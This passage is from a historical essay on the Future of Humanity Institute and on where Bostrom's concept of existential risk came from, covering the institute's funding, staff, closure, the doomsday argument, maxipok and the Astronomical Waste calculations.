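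Martin's gift in 2005 came to more than £70 million, then the largest in Oxford's history. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an oral history described in its preamble as neither unbiased nor complete, the school that Martin founded gave Bostrom's institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of the gift. Martin saw this as a "make or break century" of interlocking challenges, a view that sounds much more like Martin Rees's than Parfit's or the Extropians'.

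The institute spent its early years inside and alongside the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which Savulescu ran, and the two shared offices in Littlegate House. The institute had three paid researchers besides Bostrom. Their first big project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study the ethics of human enhancement. The Oxford part dealt with drugs and other ways of improving thought.

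Transhumanists and Oxford moral philosophers already shared an interest in human enhancement. The transhumanists wanted it, and Oxford philosophers had been writing about its ethics since Glover's book of 1984. If the two traditions met in Littlegate House in 2006, they met over enhancements such as memory pills. Extinction was a minor topic there and AI a small part of it, though staff were already worried about AI in private.

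Although this work was a sideline, it was productive. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke and AI was one of several topics. Bostrom and Ćirković edited a book on the subject that year. The staff also had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and Sandberg admits that some of the output was there to pay the bills. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, a large number for such a small group.

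Bostrom wanted people who could work on questions that had no agreed method. One was Sandberg, whom he knew from the Extropians and who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm. Sandberg interviewed at Oxford in July 2005, where he explained some neuroscience to a panel of faculty staff and mentioned that he could design websites. He started work in January 2006.

Ord, another early choice, came from moral philosophy. Singer's argument about a drowning child had already persuaded him to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, also joined, and he too had been an Extropian. Ough credits these three and Bostrom with setting the institute's tone. Of these four senior people, three came from the mailing list and only Ord came from the tradition of Parfit and Singer.

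### Lodging with Parfit

When Sandberg arrived in January 2006, he moved into a small room in Parfit's house. Bostrom already lived there, in the master bedroom, and collected the rent from a changing set of lodgers. Parfit slept in what Sandberg remembers as "a little cubby hole" and hurried at odd hours between it and his office at All Souls.

The shared house is the most vivid link between the Extropians and Oxford moral philosophy, but it is limited evidence that the two traditions merged. The stories Ough collected about the house concern a mouse that evaded humane traps until Sandberg killed it by accident, and a duel with foam swords that Bostrom fought in the street with his future wife. None of them involves a conversation about future generations, though it would be odd if the household never had one. By then Bostrom had published his definition of existential risk and "Astronomical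 Waste".

If ideas did pass between Bostrom and Parfit, the better-documented direction is from Bostrom to Parfit, as with the term Parfit borrowed for his last paper. Ough's magazine history also reports, second-hand, that Parfit received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a "work of importance". Parfit was 71 when it came out and had published his main arguments long before, so it seems more likely that Bostrom interested Parfit in AI than the reverse.

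### The chapter that became *Superintelligence*

By 2010 the enhancement work was winding down. According to Sandberg, the ethics of enhancement still interested academics and the public, but its likely effects in the coming years seemed small compared with those of global catastrophes and AI. The institute usually took up a neglected subject, showed that research on it could make progress, and handed it on once others had joined in.

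Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. Its chapter on AI kept growing, particularly the part about systems that could improve themselves, until he dropped the rest and wrote about AI alone. *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that the first machine far more intelligent than humans could determine humanity's future. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts as he wrote them, and its meetings led to several papers. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical work on AI safety.

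Conferences spread the draft further, so computer scientists heard its argument years before the public did. The institute held its first meeting specifically on AI in January 2011. Participants received an early version of the manuscript, and Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, gave a talk. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote at a 2013 meeting in Oxford on the philosophy and theory of AI.

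Bostrom's book was a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Sam Altman, who was 29 and had just taken over the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Ough raises the uncomfortable possibility that executives such as Altman would have been less alert to how powerful AI could be if the book had been less vivid. Seth Baum, who runs another institute for catastrophic risk, thinks Bostrom's picture of a single system breaking out is dated, because the field seems to be heading towards many systems. He doesn't blame Bostrom, since hardly any impressive AI existed when Bostrom was writing, and he adds that the field might yet turn back towards a single system.

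The dates weaken the merger view. Bostrom turned to AI in 2009, the year Ord and MacAskill launched a charity concerned with poverty, so effective altruism was in no position to push the institute towards AI. Population ethics didn't do so either, since the institute only set up a team on that subject after the success of *Superintelligence* had brought in more money. That book is the main reason the wider world associates Oxford with AI risk. Bostrom had been discussing thinking machines with Yudkowsky and other Extropians since the 1990s, and he brought the subject to Oxford with him.

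Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is a much better example of a merger. It combines Parfit's reasons for caring about the future with Bostrom's concept of existential risk and the scientists' evidence on asteroids and nuclear war, and it puts numbers on each danger, as an effective altruist would. But it came out six years after *Superintelligence*, and by then the worry about AI had spread well beyond Oxford.

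### The money

Sandberg attributes 60% of the institute's funding before 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to the insurer Amlin and 20% to private donors. The Martin School gave £1.3 million up to 2012 and a further £1.2 million up to 2014, and Amlin gave £0.9 million. With the donors' gifts, the total was small, between £4 million and £4.5 million over a decade. The three shares add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out research grants such as the European Union's.

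Amlin wanted help with the risk created by insurers relying on the same few mathematical models of catastrophes. One mistake in a model could make many companies fail at once, much as shared errors about mortgages had in 2008. The institute spent several years on this and in 2015 produced a way of scoring such risks. It then passed the work on, because insurance risk had never really been the staff's subject.

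A computing magnate's school and a reinsurance firm paid most of the institute's costs while Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*. The effective altruists' money came later. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave researchers at Bostrom's institute $1.8 million from a donation by Musk. Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up, gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Together, the two grants were more than three times the total in Sandberg's earlier tally. The donation behind the larger grant was then the biggest in the philosophy faculty's history, although a hiring freeze later left much of it unspent.

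Effective altruists paid for the institute's expansion, not its turn to AI. If they had paid for that turn, critics such as Gleiberman could reasonably say that donors bought the concern about AI. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, a scheme for young researchers, doctoral scholarships and a team working on biological threats.

### What the institute spun off

Some of the institute's projects returned to the communities its founders had come from. The institute helped to start the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. The blog later belonged to Robin Hanson alone, and LessWrong grew out of it. Accounts that trace the Oxford philosophers to an internet subculture tend to leave this out. By 2006 the two groups were influencing each other, which makes it hard to identify either one as the source.

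Others left the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute's administrator, became the first executive director of Rees's centre at Cambridge in 2012. Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others began the project that became AI Impacts, which gathers expert opinion on when AI will gain various abilities. The political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to lead a programme on the governance of AI. The programme's premise was that even a technically safe system would need rules about who may build and use it. It grew into the institute's largest team, then left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

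The institute's staff scattered even more widely. Jan Leike, who spent time there, later helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He has since led alignment work at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic. Ough counts dozens of former staff at the leading AI companies, in think tanks and in government. Sandberg went to the Mimir Center in Stockholm, Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Drexler still works on AI strategy. Ough writes in his book that Ord is at Forethought, an Oxford non-profit that also employs MacAskill, but in his magazine article that Ord works on AI governance at the Martin School, which provided the institute's first money.

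Ough guesses that without the institute, people would still have invented the field of AI governance, but they would have been slower to notice the dangers and had fewer trained staff. Bostrom says it is too early to tell whether the institute did good.

### The freeze and the closure

Starting in 2020, the faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring and raising money. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed the following April. In its farewell statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

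Sandberg calls it a gradual suffocation. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led the institute's forecasts of Covid-19, told Ough that he had found a donor to extend them worldwide before the second wave. Accepting the money would have been too difficult for the university, he said, partly because he wanted to pay outside software engineers. Bostrom complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, and told Ough that he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

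The university has said very little. Its spokesperson told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research, that it had decided after such consideration to close the institute, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue the work. Ough sent detailed questions and got the same statement. Staff say the arrival of Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, made relations worse. He chose not to comment. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

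The best evidence for the faculty's side comes from people who worked for Bostrom. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail when they should have used the university's system, and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept getting the bill. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a friendly but serious letter, saying that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research before the institute's relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. The institute also got Open Philanthropy to ask the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and the staff's impression is that this was badly received.

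Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, says that the philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The institute also employed more non-philosophers than philosophers, and it had outgrown the faculty that was supposed to supervise it. A head of department could have found this unmanageable without being hostile to the institute's ideas.

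The dates don't fit the idea that the charge of eugenics caused the closure, though a reader could easily infer this from Cherwell's headline, which put the two side by side. The freeze began in 2020, and Bostrom's old email to the Extropians became public only in January 2023. The fraud at Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which embarrassed people connected with effective altruism, came to light late in 2022, also after the freeze began.

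Either scandal may have made a rescue less likely. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated the email and barred him from contacting his colleagues, so the institute lost its director for months at a critical time. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The decision about the contracts followed within months. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the email had played no part in it. At the staff's farewell in a pub, Ord called the institute's death over-determined, which seems about right.

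The physics faculty had discussed taking the institute in. Staff also considered becoming independent, but they were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, even though they complained a lot about the problems that came with it.

### The Global Priorities Institute

In his book, Ough contrasted the institute with the Global Priorities Institute, a sister body that had survived the same bureaucracy. But the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, soon after the book went to press.

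The Global Priorities Institute was the more conventional of the two. The philosopher Hilary Greaves founded it in 2018 to study how to do the most good. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists published in the leading journals, ran 20 workshops and held an annual series of lectures in Parfit's memory. They also disagreed with one another in print. The institute's publications include Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism and David Thorstad's arguments against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt describes taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves. The institute closed even though it had the academic standing that Bowerman said his own had lacked.

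Its closing notice doesn't give a reason. Lack of money is one possibility, but funding had recently been plentiful. Open Philanthropy recommended £2.065 million for its running costs and later another £2.395 million, both under the heading of global catastrophic risks. Nobody has published evidence that the faculty forced it out. Still, two closures in fifteen months suggest that Oxford is a less natural home for this work than its reputation implies.

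Some of the staff have moved to London. In October 2026 the London School of Economics announced a Global Priorities Research Group led by Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, both formerly of the Oxford institute. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reports that the group has $5.3 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and will focus mainly on the large-scale challenges of transformative AI. LSE's advertisement for the first posts, *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, however, lists the ability to do research on AI as "desirable but not essential" and gives the older mission of deciding which of the world's problems are most pressing.

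### Whether the institute was part of Oxford moral philosophy

On paper, the Future of Humanity Institute belonged to Oxford's Philosophy Faculty for 19 years, and outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels. Oxford's research archive lists the institute as the publisher of Sandberg's report (2024) and the Philosophy Faculty as the author's department. The archive received the report four days before the institute closed.

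The faculty's decision to close the institute in 2024 can't settle the matter, because it came ten years after *Superintelligence* and doesn't change who taught whom in 2005. The faculty's earlier attitude is more relevant, and by most accounts it was indifferent. A don from another department told Ough that the philosophers didn't have much regard for the institute. If that is true of most of them, few can have contributed much to its thinking about AI.

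But Oxford moral philosophy extended beyond the faculty to Parfit at All Souls and Savulescu at the Uehiro Centre, both of whom are documented as having helped the institute. Savulescu told Bostrom about Martin's money. Parfit taught Ord, and for a time gave Bostrom and Sandberg somewhere to live. Neither was the source of the institute's interest in AI. The institute belonged to Oxford moral philosophy through Ord, its work on ethics and its location, but its work on AI, which made it famous, depended on people who had first been Extropians.

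## Where the concept of existential risk came from

Bostrom wrote his definition of existential risk in 2001, four years before his institute opened, so the institute's work cannot have shaped it. Some evidence of what he had read and whom he had talked to by then survives in a mailing-list archive, a doctoral thesis, and the notes and acknowledgements of his papers. It suggests that he became interested in human extinction largely through a puzzle about probability that he worked on as a graduate student in the philosophy of science.

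### A puzzle about birth ranks

According to the doomsday argument, our early place in the order of births is evidence that humanity will end fairly soon. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the argument in the early 1980s, and Leslie, a Canadian philosopher, published his defence of it in *The End of the World* (1996). Bostrom (1996) explained it with two urns in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. One urn holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You draw a ball from one of them, without knowing which, and it is number 7. The chance of that is one in ten if the urn is the small one and one in a million if it is the large one. If you first thought the two urns equally likely, you should now be 99.999% sure that you drew from the small one.

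The same reasoning can be applied to people instead of balls, numbered in order of birth. Your number is about 60 billion. Suppose only two futures are possible, one in which 100 billion people ever live and one in which 100 trillion do. If you are equally likely to be anyone on the list, you are a thousand times more likely to have your number in the short future than in the long one. Someone who had given the short future a 1% chance should therefore raise that to about 91%.

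Bostrom argued that the strength of your number as evidence depends only on how much more probable it is in one future than in the other. He was replying to the common objection that any particular number is improbable, so yours can't be evidence of anything.

Bostrom had a different objection to the doomsday argument. He imagined 303 people asleep in four buildings. Three buildings hold a hundred people each, one to a floor, and the fourth holds only three, on its lowest floors. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. If you wake up, you should be 99% sure that you are in a full building, because 300 of the 303 people are. If you then look out of the window and find that you are on the second floor, your confidence should fall to 75%, which was the chance of picking a full building. Under the doomsday argument, you would start at 75% and drop to 8%. By Bostrom's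 reasoning, the fact that you exist at all is evidence for a future with many people, and this cancels the evidence against it from your early birth.

Leslie answered that the comparison fails if the experiment happens only once, because merely possible people can't wake up anywhere. Bostrom thought the number of repetitions was irrelevant. He argued that the result depends on how many observers exist whichever way things turn out, so the simple form of the argument fails unless we can be sure there are no extraterrestrials. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* treats the urns as a distortion of Carter's reasoning. In its version, your estimate can't leave the range you started with. Someone who thinks the true chance of early doom is between 5% and 40% might move towards 40%, but never to 91%.

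This dispute belongs to the study of observation selection effects, which arise when we can only observe things that are compatible with our existence. For example, we could never find ourselves on a planet where an asteroid had wiped out all life, so our survival so far is weaker evidence about the danger from asteroids than it seems. The dispute doesn't depend on whether extinction would be bad, since the same mathematics would apply to raffle tickets.

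*Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom, 2000) is a doctoral thesis on this subject, written at the London School of Economics in a department devoted to logic and scientific method. It applies the ideas to fields such as cosmology, evolutionary biology and thermodynamics. One of its two examiners was Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists seven journal papers from before 2002, none of them on ethics. Four are on this kind of reasoning, and the others are on decision theory, memory in the brain, and how soon superintelligence might arrive.

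The puzzle also mattered to Bostrom as a transhumanist. In *The Doomsday argument*, from July 1997, he urged the Extropians to take it up again because they had discussed it about six months earlier without reaching a conclusion. He called it "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view". Transhumanists hoped for a vast posthuman future, and if that future came, everyone on the mailing list would have been born extraordinarily early. Anyone who accepted the doomsday argument had to think such a future unlikely. So by 1997 Bostrom had a reason to think about extinction that did not come from Parfit.

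Leslie's interest in extinction was ethical as well as mathematical, as the subtitle of his book, *The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*, shows. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) lists threats to humanity including nuclear and biological war, runaway greenhouse warming, nanotechnology, high-energy physics experiments, and computers that replace humans entirely. It also lists a threat from philosophy, the arguments of those who "see no duty to keep the human race in existence". Leslie clearly knew the position that Narveson's principle implies. If population ethics reached Bostrom before 2001, Leslie is the most likely source.

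### From Palo Alto to Berlin

Bostrom gave the first known presentation of the concept to the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), he spoke at a gathering of its senior associates on 20–22 April 2001. The talk was subtitled "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". Soon afterwards, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered Foresight's readers an expanded version on "what I call 'existential risks'" and suggested that it might become a white paper for the institute.

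On 12 May Bostrom announced the paper to the Extropians in a message signed from Yale, where he was a lecturer from 2000 to 2002. He told them that he had presented it to Foresight and would give it again at Transvision, a transhumanist conference in Berlin (Bostrom 2001, *Existential Risks*). So the first people known to have heard or read about existential risk were nanotechnologists and transhumanists.

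The abstract Bostrom sent to the Extropians mailing list in May 2001 mentioned only two sources of danger, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. The abstract he published in 2002 begins with "well-known threats such as nuclear holocaust" and then turns to the new technologies. The full paper may have discussed nuclear war all along, but he evidently didn't think it essential to a summary for the Extropians. This is some evidence against the view that the concept grew out of fear of nuclear weapons.

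He also changed what was at stake, from the potential of "human civilization" in the early abstract to that of Earth-originating intelligent life in the published one, which would include our descendants even if they were no longer human. According to a note in the published paper, he wrote at least part of it, a passage on defence spending, before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) appeared in the transhumanists' *Journal of Evolution and Technology* with Yale's philosophy department as his address. The copy on his website now has "Oxford University" under his name, which could easily mislead a reader about where the concept began.

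### The definition and its classes

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom first sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A person can recover from a car theft, and a country can recover from a recession. Death is "terminal" for a person, as genocide is for a people. Thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can endure it. An existential risk is both global and terminal. The original definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humanity.

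The definition excludes catastrophes from which humanity could recover, such as a Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for a decade or a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. It includes the first atomic test. Physicists now know that the test couldn't have ignited the atmosphere, but they could not rule this out then, and Bostrom defined risk by what people had reason to believe at the time.

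He divided existential risks into four classes:

- Bangs: intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or by design.
- Crunches: human life goes on, but humanity permanently loses the chance to become posthuman.
- Shrieks: a posthuman world arrives, but it achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses nearly everything we value.

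The names "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers" come from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and from a book on general relativity by the philosopher of science John Earman. The definitions are transhumanist, since crunches, shrieks and whimpers make sense only by comparison with a good posthuman future. A reader who doesn't want that future has little reason to call a crunch a disaster. Parfit's argument covers only bangs.

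Bostrom described particular dangers within each class and ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought them. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, which he based on another argument he had developed from observation selection effects. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Engineered viruses came next, and asteroids and runaway warming were at the bottom.

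Bostrom also included superintelligence in his list of remedies. He thought we would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that having it early would help with the other risks, especially those of nanotechnology. I. J. Good had made a similar case for haste in 1965, but Bostrom did not cite him.

Bostrom drew on his doctoral work in the part of the paper on probability. You can estimate the chance of disaster directly, by adding up the individual dangers, or indirectly, from general facts about our situation. His indirect evidence included the simulation argument and the absence of visible aliens, which might mean that civilisations tend to destroy themselves. He also discussed the doomsday argument, but thought it would be a mistake to apply it to our actual case. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but gave no calculation for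 this figure, so nobody could check it.

### Maxipok

The paper ends with a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose one policy has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and leads to a splendid future if it succeeds, while another has a 91% chance but leads to a decent future. Maxipok favours the second, because both futures count equally as okay.

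Bostrom contrasted this with maximin, the decision rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so the worst case of every act is extinction. He argued that following maximin would therefore mean choosing whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near, and that we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

He allowed that there are moral aims other than maxipok. But he complained that altruists waste effort on "feel-good projects" when they could do much more good elsewhere, and he wanted people who worked on global safety to get more credit than other philanthropists. The passage cited a paper by Robin Hanson on altruism in health care. Effective altruists later made similar comparisons between causes.

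### Who is in the reference list

Bostrom's 2002 paper has 104 references, none of them to Parfit, Sidgwick, Smart or Narveson. Fifteen are by Bostrom, alone or with others, and eight are by Hanson. Another eight are by three writers on nanotechnology, Drexler, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. On thinking machines, Bostrom cited Vinge, Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Yudkowsky's 2001 text on "Friendly AI", but not Turing, Wiener or Good.

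Bostrom also did not cite Russell, Schell or Sagan, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons. He did cite Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, a remark by John von Neumann and the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Schell and Sagan, like Parfit, had written about the loss of future generations, which sets extinction apart from other catastrophes.

Bostrom may have read Parfit without citing him, but he cited other work freely and had several natural places to mention Parfit. He cites economists on how far to discount the future when he says that counting future generations multiplies the harm of an existential disaster, and he refers the reader to a chapter of Leslie's book when he raises the ethics of extinction. John Rawls, the best-known moral philosopher in the reference list, is there only because he used the word "maximin" in another sense.

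The paper also does not yet settle the crucial moral question of whether to count possible people or present ones. Bostrom remarked that many people now alive want to become posthuman. If that is a large part of what makes the posthuman future desirable, he wrote, even a smooth transition in eighty years' time would be an existential disaster, because nearly everyone now living would have died before it. This raised "a profound axiological problem", a problem about what is valuable, and he did not try to resolve it. Beard and Torres nevertheless find total utilitarianism in this paper as well as in the one that followed.

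In the acknowledgements, Bostrom thanked Leslie and Hanson for comments and Peter Singer, the only major moral philosopher named, for discussions. This is firm evidence that Bostrom and Singer were in contact before effective altruism existed, and it is better than any evidence linking Bostrom with Parfit at that date. Bostrom didn't say what he and Singer discussed. Singer's ethics of giving might have encouraged the remarks about feel-good projects, but so might Hanson, whom Bostrom did cite.

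### The arithmetic of waste

The total view is central to *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which Bostrom published in *Utilitas*, a journal devoted to utilitarianism. By then he held a British Academy fellowship at Oxford. In the paper, he thanked the Oxford moral philosophers John Broome and Roger Crisp, along with Hanson, Ćirković and the philosopher James Lenman.

The question is how much we lose for every year that we delay settling the stars. Ćirković had put the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives a century by estimating how much useful energy goes to waste, but that assumed a civilisation could use all of it. Bostrom preferred a lower figure, and reached it in four steps:

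1. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations a second, which makes 10⁵⁵ a second in all.
3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so those computers could run 10³⁸ human minds at once.
4. If each mind lives for a hundred years, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives.

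A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person, he also calculated the loss assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom took his figures for stars and brains from the futurists. The figure of 10⁴² operations comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury on giant computers built around stars, and the ideas about nanotechnology come from Drexler's work. To get from the number of lives to their value, Bostrom used utilitarian ethics, assuming that these lives would be worth living and that each one adds to the value of the world, however many others there are.

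Bostrom put safety ahead of speed, although these figures seem to favour speed. Suppose a settled universe would last for T years and produce good lives at a steady rate. A delay of d years loses d years' worth of lives, while cutting the risk of never settling the universe by p saves p × T years' worth on average. The delay is therefore justified whenever d is smaller than p × T. If T is a billion years and p is one percentage point, a delay of up to ten million years is justified, which is the figure Bostrom gave. With the same T, a ten-year delay would be justified if it cut the risk by more than one part in a hundred million.

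The rate at which the universe produces lives appears on both sides of this comparison, so it cancels out. The figure of 10³⁸ makes the paper memorable, but the case for putting safety before speed would be the same if the future held only ten billion people at a time. That case depends on the future being long and on future lives counting, and Parfit had assumed both in 1984.

### What changes for people alive now

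Bostrom then considered a person-affecting view. On that view, if nobody alive at the time would live to see the stars settled, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people then living. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be like saving sixty million people. He called reducing the risk very important but not completely dominating, and placed extinction among disasters such as poverty and disease.

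The far future matters more to a person-affecting utilitarian if some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from it, perhaps because researchers learn to stop ageing. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of that below 1%. Extinction would then deprive living people of an enormous future, but so would delay, since some would die waiting. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to balance safety against speed, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

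Bostrom's 2002 paper gives a figure of 150,000 deaths a day worldwide, or about 55 million a year, which was roughly 0.9% of the people then alive. If everyone who lived to see the new technology gained an equally long life, a year's delay would be worth it only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.9 percentage points. On the total view, a cut of that size would justify a delay of nine million years.

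More than twenty years later, Bostrom worked out what the person-affecting view implies for AI in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that people now alive can expect another forty years on average, and that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence that has a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. When he allows for safety research that makes waiting worthwhile, the best delay is usually still less than ten years.

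Bostrom presents this as one perspective among several. He writes that existential risk becomes a central concern on the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist, and he leaves that analysis for later work. Still, the paper shows how much the concept's practical importance depends on ethical assumptions, since the dangers are the same on both views, but on one of them it can be worth taking a risk of universal death that would horrify most people.

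Bostrom's 2003 paper doesn't mention Parfit either. Its note on utilitarians' refusal to discount the future cites Richard Brandt, an American utilitarian. Another note relies on the non-identity problem, which philosophers generally associate with Parfit. Bostrom knew the argument by 2003, but he treated it as common knowledge and didn't name a source.

### Parfit arrives in 2013

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) quotes at length Parfit's comparison of peace with the two nuclear wars, and uses his figures. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, even without space travel or simulated minds. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of saving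 a million people.

Bostrom introduced the quotation by saying Parfit "made a similar point", which is how an author usually credits a parallel rather than a source. In a note he dated the notion of existential risk to his own 2002 paper. At the end he thanked Parfit, Ord, Beckstead and Martin Rees for comments and discussion. By then he had shared a house with Parfit and run an institute in Oxford for years, so the acknowledgement isn't evidence about Parfit's influence on him in 2001.

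Bostrom later replaced his original categories of existential risk (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He also replaced "posthumanity" with "technological maturity" in the definitions of these categories. The new wording sounds less transhumanist, but much of the content is the same, because a technologically mature civilisation could redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. He added the word "desirable" to the definition of existential risk itself, and acknowledged that the concept is therefore partly a judgement about value.

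The moral assumptions in this paper are much more explicit than in 2002. Bostrom said he was assuming that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. He then looked for support outside utilitarianism. He quoted Robert Adams, who had proposed in a review of *Reasons and Persons* that we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. He suggested that we may have a duty to hand on what our ancestors left us, and he also cited Lenman's contrary view that it hardly matters when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon. Bostrom had used the concept of existential risk for more than a decade before he connected it to Parfit's last chapter in this way, though readers who know it only from this paper could reasonably suppose that it grew out of that chapter.

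### What the documents settle

Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" and was the first to put extinction and lost potential into a single category. His emphasis on potential came from transhumanism, as did most of his list of technological dangers, although Leslie had already published a similar list. His methods of estimating the danger came from the philosophy of science, in which he was trained. His reason for giving existential risk priority over almost everything else came from moral philosophy, and he did not set it out in full until 2003, when he was at Oxford and had comments from Broome and Crisp.

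Parfit easily passes the test of priority. On the published record, he fails the test of contact for 2001, and the evidence of his influence in 2003 is only indirect. Leslie passes both tests, so he has a better documented claim than Parfit to be the concept's ancestor, though accounts of its Oxford origins rarely discuss him at length.

Unpublished papers could change this account. The most useful would be Bostrom's letters and emails to Leslie between 1996 and 2001, which might show whether they discussed the ethics of extinction or only the probabilities. A record of his conversations with Singer would show whether the complaint about feel-good projects began there. Broome's and Crisp's comments on the draft of "Astronomical Waste" would show whether Bostrom already held the total view or took it further at their prompting. The version of the 2002 paper that he posted on a public website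 in May 2001 should be the easiest to find, and comparing it with the published text would show when he added nuclear war and future generations. A dated note of when he first read *Reasons and Persons* would be the most decisive document, because Parfit could have shaped the concept from the start if Bostrom read the book as a student in the 1990s, but not if he first read it as Parfit's lodger.

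## How effective altruism moved from poverty to AI

By 2003 Bostrom had defined existential risk and argued that reducing it should come first, but he had no movement of donors behind him. Effective altruism, which later took up his cause, began with efforts to treat parasitic worms and a pledge to give to charity. Its founders had become interested in poverty by reading Peter Singer.

### The pond

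Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in November 1971, when he was teaching at Oxford. Poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned millions of people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees, and rich countries were sending little help. His argument has three premises:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
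3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering by giving money to relief agencies, and what they would give up matters far less.

It follows that they ought to give, and that giving is a duty, although most people treat it as a kindness.

Singer defended the second premise with an example. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. He argued that a child's death in Bengal is no less bad for being far away. He also argued that we aren't excused from giving because millions of others could give, just as a bystander at the pond isn't excused because other people are standing there doing nothing.

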